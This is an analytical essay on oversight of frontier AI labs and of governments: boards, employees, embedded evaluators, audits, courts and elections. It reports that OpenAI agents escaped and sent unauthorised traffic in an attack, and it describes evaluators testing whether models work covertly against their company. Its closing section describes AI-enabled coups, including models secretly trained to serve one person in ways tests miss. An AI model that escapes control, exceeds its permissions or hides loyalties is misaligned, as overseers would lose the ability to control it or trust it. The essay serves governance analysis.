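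Two such committees would prevent about 88 percent of the harm if they worked independently. But most checks on a lab rely on information from the lab, so they tend to miss the same problems.

The hardest part of checking company leaders is often acting in time. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. To catch the problem in May, outside reviewers would have had to understand it two months sooner than the company's own staff, who had full access. Regulators also leave powers unused. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its lesser powers, but never its strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

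### The five days in November 2023

The best-known attempt to stop an AI executive took place at OpenAI. A six-member nonprofit board controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission before investors' profits. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six removed Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as chair of the board. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learnt of the decision shortly before the public did.

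The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they did not control the staff, the money or the computers. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees were threatening to do so. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Late on 21 November it agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to remove Altman, kept his seat.

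The directors passed three of the four tests. They saw a problem, though largely through evidence that two executives had collected (the testimony on Altman's honesty covers the quality of that evidence), they challenged him, and they used their power to stop him. They failed the fourth because the stop did not last, and three of the four directors who used that power lost their seats. Future directors at any lab will have noticed that these directors fared worse by acting than they would have by keeping quiet.

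Altman's supporters would say that the board deserved to lose because it gave the staff and the public almost no explanation. A board with a successor ready and its reasons in writing might have won, so the episode does not prove that such boards are powerless. It is also weak evidence about whether directors could hold back a dangerous model, because dismissing a popular founder forced employees to choose sides, which a two-month delay to one release probably would not do.

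### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired at the time by the computer scientist Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, can delay a release, but no use of this power is publicly known. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. He could have said how many times it had done so without revealing any secrets.

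Two features weaken the Foundation as a check. Most of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they supervise decisions they helped to make. And most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, about 26 percent at the time of the restructuring, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also shrinks the Foundation's charitable budget. But a disaster would shrink it far more, and the committee's members must put the mission first when they decide safety questions.

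Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not have the second problem, because its members own no shares in the company. It can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors and has been appointing them since 2024, when it chose the software executive Jay Kreps. But appointing directors is a slow way to block a decision. A trustee who learnt that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model in two days could complain to the directors and ask for an outside review, but would then have to rely on the board to stop the release.

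The Trust can also lose its powers. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The company defended this as a safeguard in case the experimental structure worked badly. How much the Trust counts in Anthropic's favour depends partly on whether that clause survives and how large the majority must be.

### Founders who control the votes

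Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. He can replace any director who opposes him. Elon Musk also controls most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The directors of both companies can ask questions and resign in protest, but they cannot overrule the founder for long.

This affects the Accord, under which both companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Even competent and brave members of such a committee would keep their seats only as long as the founder wanted.

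Founder control has an advantage too. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year while investors complained, and shareholders could not remove him. The chief executive of an ordinary company might lose their job for that. Concentrated votes protect good decisions if the founder can be trusted, but otherwise they remove the most important check and leave only employees, outsiders and the law.

### What employees can do

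Employees pass the first test better than anyone, because they run the experiments and read the logs. They can refuse a task, leave or speak out. A lab depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom its competitors would readily hire, so employees can influence its leaders when many of them threaten to take these steps together.

The usual example of employees checking company leaders is Google, where they stopped one contract but could not bind the company permanently. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

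One person acting alone achieves much less. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew attention around the world, but Anthropic continued training. Employees can also lose their jobs for speaking to outsiders. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with an outside report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, colleagues who work with outsiders now have a reason to say less.

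Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without being punished. No frontier lab is known to give junior researchers a similar power. Whistleblower laws protect people who report a problem but don't give them the power to stop it.

Employees can also use their leverage for whatever they want. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to defeat a board that was trying to exercise oversight. They may have been right about Altman, but they also had a financial interest in the outcome, because the crisis threatened a sale that would have let them cash in their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

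### A proposal for auditing labs

Outsiders have less to lose from a delay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify labs' safety and security claims, much as accountants verify a company's finances. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several of his co-authors work for groups that already evaluate labs and would probably get more work if such audits became common.

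The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. Auditors would interview staff and look at training, computer security, internal use and how managers make safety decisions. Each conclusion would lapse automatically when the facts behind it changed, since a report on a model may be out of date within weeks.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the reader can rely on them. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

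- At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system.
- At the higher levels, they take less on faith and examine the company as a whole.
- At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

The first level matches current best practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for every frontier developer and want the leading labs to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. So passing an independent audit does not prove that a lab hid nothing, because no auditor can currently provide such proof.

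Even a perfect audit would pass only two of the four tests. It would help outsiders see and challenge a problem, but the proposal gives auditors no power to halt a release. Brundage and colleagues rely on pressure from insurers, investors, government buyers and others who read the results. They also want a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, which would give them something to lose if they missed a problem.

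### Have the embedded evaluators arrived?

The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised in September are a step towards this, and at Anthropic they are largely in place. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although they may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what the company removed.

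OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November, and the terms are much tighter:

| Evaluator | Lab | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the company's risks and publish the results | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
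| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Check whether models work covertly against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of the company's own tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
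| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

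Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be harsh, but the published terms mostly support its objection. thezvi is less critical. He thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and that the work is valuable, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He adds that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

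Under the audit rules used earlier for promises, Altman's promise is unmet so far. It is too early to call it broken, because he set no deadline and OpenAI calls the programme a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, whose commitments are much less demanding than what Altman asked for in September.

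The limits on publication matter as much as the limits on access. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. This right is a real protection because readers who know what is missing from a report can lower their confidence in it.

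Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that assessors must also give OpenAI time to fix the problems they find before publishing them. Computer security researchers do the same because announcing a flaw early helps attackers. But disclosing a problem such as a manager ignoring a warning cannot help an attacker, so delaying it protects only the company.

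### What evaluators have achieved

Outsiders can contradict a lab. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument centred on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

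A later case shows what inside access adds. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR could read, Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate was just under two and that it considered a figure above two plausible, although it thought the central estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate but left a weaker impression of the speed-up than the private figures did, and nobody without access could have found that out.

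A lab can let outside evaluators see everything and still leave them too little time to find a problem. When three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow.

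These evaluators also have no power to stop a company from acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a model, have three things his evaluators lack: an income the bank cannot cut off, a set of increasingly severe measures, and the power to impose the most severe ones. Their proposal, which would need no new law, is for each lab to sign a contract giving an outside supervisor authority to halt a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

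Labs would object that a supervisor who bears none of the commercial cost may order too many stops. Giving each stop an expiry date and a quick appeal would partly address this. A harder problem is that a lab could leave the contract if a stop would cost it billions. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that only a law can bind an unwilling company.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to soften its reports. Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future fees, and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. An honest report then costs the auditor $3 million on average. If a softened report has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $40 million through damage to its reputation, the softened report costs $2 million on average. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy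 company Enron's accounts while earning millions from it, faced much the same choice.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to a random group of plants. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants themselves polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging an AI model. Still, the results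 strongly support a pooled fund, which Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for AI labs.

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though labs have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no money for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Like payment, this support gives the groups a reason to avoid quarrels with the labs. They could survive a quarrel, but they would lose the access their work depends on.

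Accenture, the consulting firm, is a harder case. Anthropic pays it directly as an embedded evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. By that standard, Accenture's reports should count for less than METR's, however competent its staff are. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but it may find it hard to judge a client that may want to buy it.

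### What the law can stop

The European Commission has the strongest power of any outside check to stop a release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €30 billion in sales could owe €900 million. But the Commission can withdraw a model only within the EU, and its enforcement powers are four months old. Officials may hesitate to use them against American companies when that could start a trade dispute.

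American states rely mostly on disclosure. California's law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned labs from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the bill's only real means of blocking a release. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which AVERI had endorsed. MINT Research describes auditors' access to non-public information as becoming a legal obligation. Labs would then no longer be free to refuse auditors, though how much this changes will depend on who chooses the auditors.

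All these laws may be temporary. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing one. Supporters of federal pre-emption have a fair point that a lab cannot sensibly train a different model for each state. A national law with equal or stronger duties would solve that problem, but overriding state laws before passing one would remove existing checks with only a promise to replace them.

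### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

Older laws may be more dangerous to the labs than the new ones. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI responds that it is being singled out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

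Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Losing those profits could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty. The suit is also moderately good evidence that Bonta is serious, because California benefits financially from AI companies. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that they attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. However, suing an unpopular company seldom hurts an elected official, which weakens this evidence.

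Lawsuits are an inherently late check on company leaders. Bonta filed four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. Lawsuits may work better as a way to uncover information. Musk's case against Altman brought out memos that no evaluator had published, and Bonta's lawyers will be able to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can also compel companies to hand over documents. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to work with the companies he is investigating. If the inquiry ends without a public report, outsiders will not know whether he found nothing or chose not to pursue the inquiry.

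### The checks compared

Employees and evaluators see the most but can stop very little. Those with the legal power to stop a release have either never shown that they would use it or have had it only since August. The table's last column therefore deserves more weight than the column about stopping, because several of these bodies hold that power in law but not in practice.

| Check | Can it see the problem? | Can it challenge the decision? | Can it stop it in time? | Does it suffer for failing? | Has anyone used or tested the stop? |
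|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's foundation and safety committee | Partly; it depends on the company's reports | Yes | Yes, on paper | A little; a disaster would shrink its stake | The old board removed Altman for five days; the committee won't disclose its record |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly, through risk reports and outside reviews | Yes | Only by changing the directors | Little beyond reputation | It has appointed directors; no known stop |
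| Boards of Meta and SpaceX | Yes, if managers tell them | Yes | Not against the founder | Somewhat; shareholders can sue | No known case |
| Employees | Yes, better than anyone | Yes, at some risk to their jobs | Only if many act together | They often lose more by acting | Google's staff ended a contract in 2018; OpenAI's reversed their board in 2023 |
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly | Yes, in public | No | Its reputation | It has no stop |
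| OpenAI's four assessors | Partly, within an agreed scope | Yes, subject to redactions | No | Their reputations | They have no stop |
| European Commission | Yes, if it asks | Yes | Yes, but only in Europe | Little | Too new to judge |
| State attorneys general | Late, through incident reports and lawsuits | Yes, in court | Seldom | Voters can remove most of them | California's case is pending |
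| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if it demands documents | Yes | Seldom; it usually needs a court order | Little | Its inquiry is still open |

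## Testing the checks on government leaders

Governments hold the strongest powers to stop an AI company, so it matters who can stop a government. Rosenbacke and colleagues intend their four-part test to apply to ministries as much as to labs, but ministries may find the requirement to act in time even harder to meet. A president can order a missile strike in minutes. Anthropic switched off its two best models within hours of the June order. An AI release is slower, since the government's voluntary review lets officials have a model for up to 30 days beforehand. Most of the checks on American leaders are too slow to stop a strike, and some are too slow even for a release.

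### Voters and legislators

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats elections as a way for people to keep a government's aims in line with their own, since leaders who stray can lose office. Leaders can resist this pressure by restricting what citizens may say, and AI may help those in power more than it helps voters. Americans also choose a president only every four years, so a vote cannot stop a particular release or strike. The next election mostly restrains leaders who hope to win it, and Trump cannot run again.

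Voters have punished officials over AI at least once. In November 2025 Georgians replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity, after a campaign about rising power bills and the data centres that run AI. A dangerous decision about a model is much harder for voters to notice than a power bill. Companies can also help choose the officials who will oversee them. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and made Alex Bores, the New York legislator, its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

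Legislators can act sooner. Several of Trump's advisers wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it, and congressional leaders left a similar ban out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. This kept the state laws in force, but Congress could not stop Trump from having his task force challenge them in court.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a better check on long wars than on quick strikes. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. If AI helps to pick the targets for a one-night raid, the raid will be over before the report is due. Congress can pass a ban on future raids of this kind, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

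### Why courts defer on national security

Courts have probably done more than any other check to restrain American leaders over AI in 2026, mainly in the Anthropic cases. Judges can issue a short emergency order within hours or days, but a longer-lasting one usually takes weeks. Judge Lin took 17 days after Anthropic sued to block the measures challenged in her court. If Anthropic had sued on the first day of the 19-day shutdown in June and won as fast, its customers would have regained access only two days sooner.

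When the government invokes national security, judges usually accept its view of the danger, partly because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief and officials have intelligence and expertise that judges lack. A judge may also share the blame for an attack after wrongly blocking a security measure, but will seldom hear about the harm from wrongly allowing one. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, traces this deference from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports in the Civil War to the travel bans of Trump's first term. He also lists exceptions. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, and in 2008 it let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, though the first of them had been there for more than six years by then.

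Deferring to officials is most dangerous when they know their evidence is weak. In the 1944 Korematsu case, the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Justice Department admitted in 2011 that the government's lawyers had not told the justices about a naval intelligence report that undercut the military's claims.

Winning in court is therefore weak evidence that a government had good reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that courts uphold 95 percent of security decisions that rest on good reasons and 75 percent of the others. A win then multiplies the odds that the government's reasons were good by less than 1.3, while a loss divides them by 5.

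In the Washington case, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, and Biden had appointed Lin, so a cautious reader will discount both rulings somewhat. The dissent is harder to attribute to party, because the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. She warned that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

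Rozenshtein expects the problem to grow. More than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke in October 2025, and he thinks AI-assisted attacks could supply reasons for new ones indefinitely, so that deference meant for rare crises becomes routine. He may underrate the courts. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down one of his examples, the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency law, but by then importers had been paying them for about a year.

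### How leaders treat the people who watch them

Inspectors general work inside government departments, investigating waste and abuse and reporting to both Congress and the department's head. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 of them. Each got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the inspectors general of only two cabinet departments kept their jobs, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*.

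Since 2008 a president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. Law & Crime explains that Trump dismissed inspectors in his first term while giving little reason beyond a loss of confidence, and that Congress responded in 2022 by also requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons". Eight of the inspectors he dismissed in his second term sued. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported that on 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that losing 30 days in the job was not irreparable harm and that Trump could lawfully remove them again after giving notice. She left their claim for back pay open until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case.

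It took eight months to establish that the president had ignored a 30-day rule, and by then he had nominated replacements for several of the eight inspectors. The rule was meant to give Congress a month to object, not to give inspectors a veto. Trump denied Congress that month by dismissing the inspectors by email without notice. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House had called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". If some of them did abuse their position, the law let Trump explain that to Congress case by case.

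Before Trump's dismissals, Ronald Reagan had dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, though he later rehired some. The offices kept working after Trump's dismissals. In January 2026 the inspector general at Veterans Affairs, one of the departments whose inspector Trump had dismissed, warned that its health service had no formal way to track risks to patients from AI chat tools. This shows that a new inspector can still criticise a department, but we know less about whether one would criticise the president.

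In September 2026, after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected guardrails for AI and wrote that the only one it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. Two weeks later he signed the Accord, which includes a request that companies accept auditors and independent committees but no similar checks on the government's own use of AI. So he evidently sees some value in outside checks, at least on companies. His supporters could reply that the remark was a slogan, not a policy, and that he, unlike Amodei, was elected. But if they accept the remark, they would have to trust any future president in the same way, including one they think neither strong nor smart.

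### Civil servants, states and the press

Chief Justice John Roberts made a more careful case for presidential control in Trump v. Slaughter, which the Supreme Court decided six to three in June 2026. He wrote that a president needs "officers he can trust", and that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. *Federal Court Defies Supreme Court, Rules Trump Can't Fire DEI Officers* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media, quotes the passage. The ruling lets a president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission is investigating the AI labs, so a president could now replace its members to end the inquiry or aim it at a company that had criticised him.

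Ordinary civil servants still have more protection, though courts are still deciding how much. The administration has dismissed some of them, citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October, Judge Jesse Furman held that such firings break civil service law and violate the separation of powers, as Wagner reported in *Judge* (2026). *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in early December a judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes an appeal over two immigration judges that could affect federal workers more widely.

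On 10 May 2025 the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who ran the US Copyright Office, a day after the office released a report questioning whether AI companies may always train on copyrighted work without permission. A Democratic congressman said the timing was no coincidence. The government argued that the president had the right to remove her, and an appeals court let her return that September while her case continued. Nobody has proved that the report led to her dismissal, but the timing may make other officials wary of publishing similar findings.

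Federal officials can report wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers. Trump removed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A judge ordered his reinstatement, but an appeals court let the removal take effect on 5 March (Roll Call, 2025). Dellinger dropped his case the next day.

American states can restrain their own officials. Since January 2026, for example, a Texas law has barred government bodies there from using AI to score citizens on their social behaviour. But a state cannot regulate how the Pentagon or the federal police use AI, and can only sue or refuse to help.

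The press is quicker and often notices what Congress has missed. In February 2026, about six weeks after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the raid. The report came in time to inform the debate over military limits, but too late to affect the operation. Leaders can make such reporting harder. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon press passes rather than accept new rules that they thought could be used to punish ordinary reporting. The Pentagon said the rules protected security.

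| Check | How soon it can act | Can it stop the leader? | What it loses by failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Fixed dates, up to four years apart for a president | Yes, but not a particular decision | Voters suffer the harm themselves |
| Congress | Days if its members agree, usually months | Yes, with two-thirds of both houses after a veto | Some members may lose their seats |
| Federal courts | Hours or days for a short emergency order, usually weeks for a longer-lasting one | Yes, but seldom on national security | Little, because judges serve for life |
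| Inspectors general | Months | No | Little; they risk more by acting |
| Civil servants | Minutes, if they refuse an order | Sometimes, if enough refuse | Possible prosecution later, though refusing may cost them their jobs |
| States | Weeks to sue, months to pass a law | Only through the courts | Officials may lose elections |
| The press | Hours after a leak | No | Readers and reputation |

Of the checks in this table, only refusal by civil servants and soldiers can take effect as quickly as a military order, but no law lets an individual civil servant or soldier halt a policy.

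### The state's own testers

Politicians who make decisions about an AI model need someone to tell them what it can do. Britain has a larger civilian team for this than the United States. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and reported a budget of £66 million a year, roughly eight or nine times what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation receives.

Both bodies depend on labs for access. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, so a good tester with no legal power can still get results. But a lab can also keep testers waiting. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges over Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model whose release neither body could have stopped. TIME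 reported that the company had given the model to the British institute only after releasing it.

Their independence is also limited, because each belongs to a ministry whose job includes promoting the industry. On the day in February 2025 when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the institute's ministry also announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services. Nothing suggests that the partnership altered a test result, but the institute's staff work for ministers who want the companies' investment.

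The two bodies are even weaker as checks on politicians. They advise the government, and ministers don't have to tell anyone when they ignore the advice. Belfield proposed in 2024 that regulators should eventually use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be released. That would supply the missing authority to stop a release, but it would also give a president a new way to reward friendly companies. Congress would once have protected such a regulator by letting the president dismiss its members only for misconduct or neglect, but it probably can't do so after Slaughter.

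### How the checks differ between political systems

A parliament can remove a prime minister much faster than Americans can remove a president. Liz Truss announced her resignation about six weeks after taking office in 2022, after her own party turned against her. But a prime minister with a loyal majority meets less resistance than a president facing a hostile Congress. British prime ministers can also order military action without a parliamentary vote. David Cameron asked Parliament to approve strikes on Syria in 2013 and accepted its refusal. Theresa May ordered strikes there in 2018 without asking Parliament first.

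In Britain in 2025, the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over a data bill because peers wanted AI companies to reveal which copyrighted works they had used. The elected Commons prevailed in June. The peers had delayed the bill by months and won a promise of official reports on the subject, but they did not change the main decision.

Checks on a president can work quickly in an emergency. Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Within three hours, 190 members of the National Assembly, some of whom had climbed fences to get in, voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

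The European Union spreads power more widely, which makes it hard for one person to misuse the system but equally hard for anyone to act quickly. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, but it has no army, the Court of Justice can review its decisions, and the European Parliament can dismiss it with a two-thirds majority. A motion to dismiss it failed in July 2025, with 175 votes for and 360 against.

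In China the Communist Party controls the courts, the main news media and corruption investigators. Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, and in 2018 the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. The state can stop a company. In 2020 regulators halted the record share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading began, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them in public. A Chinese lab that objected to a military use could not expect to sue the defence ministry and win, as Anthropic did in California. Even so, China's leaders need some cooperation from the public. The government dropped its strict Covid controls in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, although the cost and failure of the controls also contributed.

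*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different regimes across ten stages, from design to use. The features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases, gaps in oversight and safeguards that exist only for show, did not match regime type neatly. Many of these systems were not advanced. Someone judging an elected leader should therefore look at what the government has built and who may inspect it, as well as at the constitution.

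### Ruling with fewer people

During those hours in Seoul, soldiers entered the National Assembly but did not stop the vote. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not passed the order on. Yoon denied giving it. Whichever man is right, the outcome depended partly on what the soldiers were willing to do.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police, officials and engineers, who can refuse, stall, leak or change sides. If AI systems could do those jobs as well as people, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need the people. Davidson discusses the argument at length with Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

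The more people an unlawful order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that an order needs the help of 50 people, that each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If AI does most of the work and only 5 people are needed, the chance rises to 77 percent. Real people watch one another, so obedience and refusal both spread, and a leader can often replace one person who refuses. Even so, a leader might prefer AI to reluctant staff because fewer people would be able to refuse.

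Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government fills the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey him or her personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build a model trains it to serve them, in a way that later tests fail to find.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group keeps the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design to itself.

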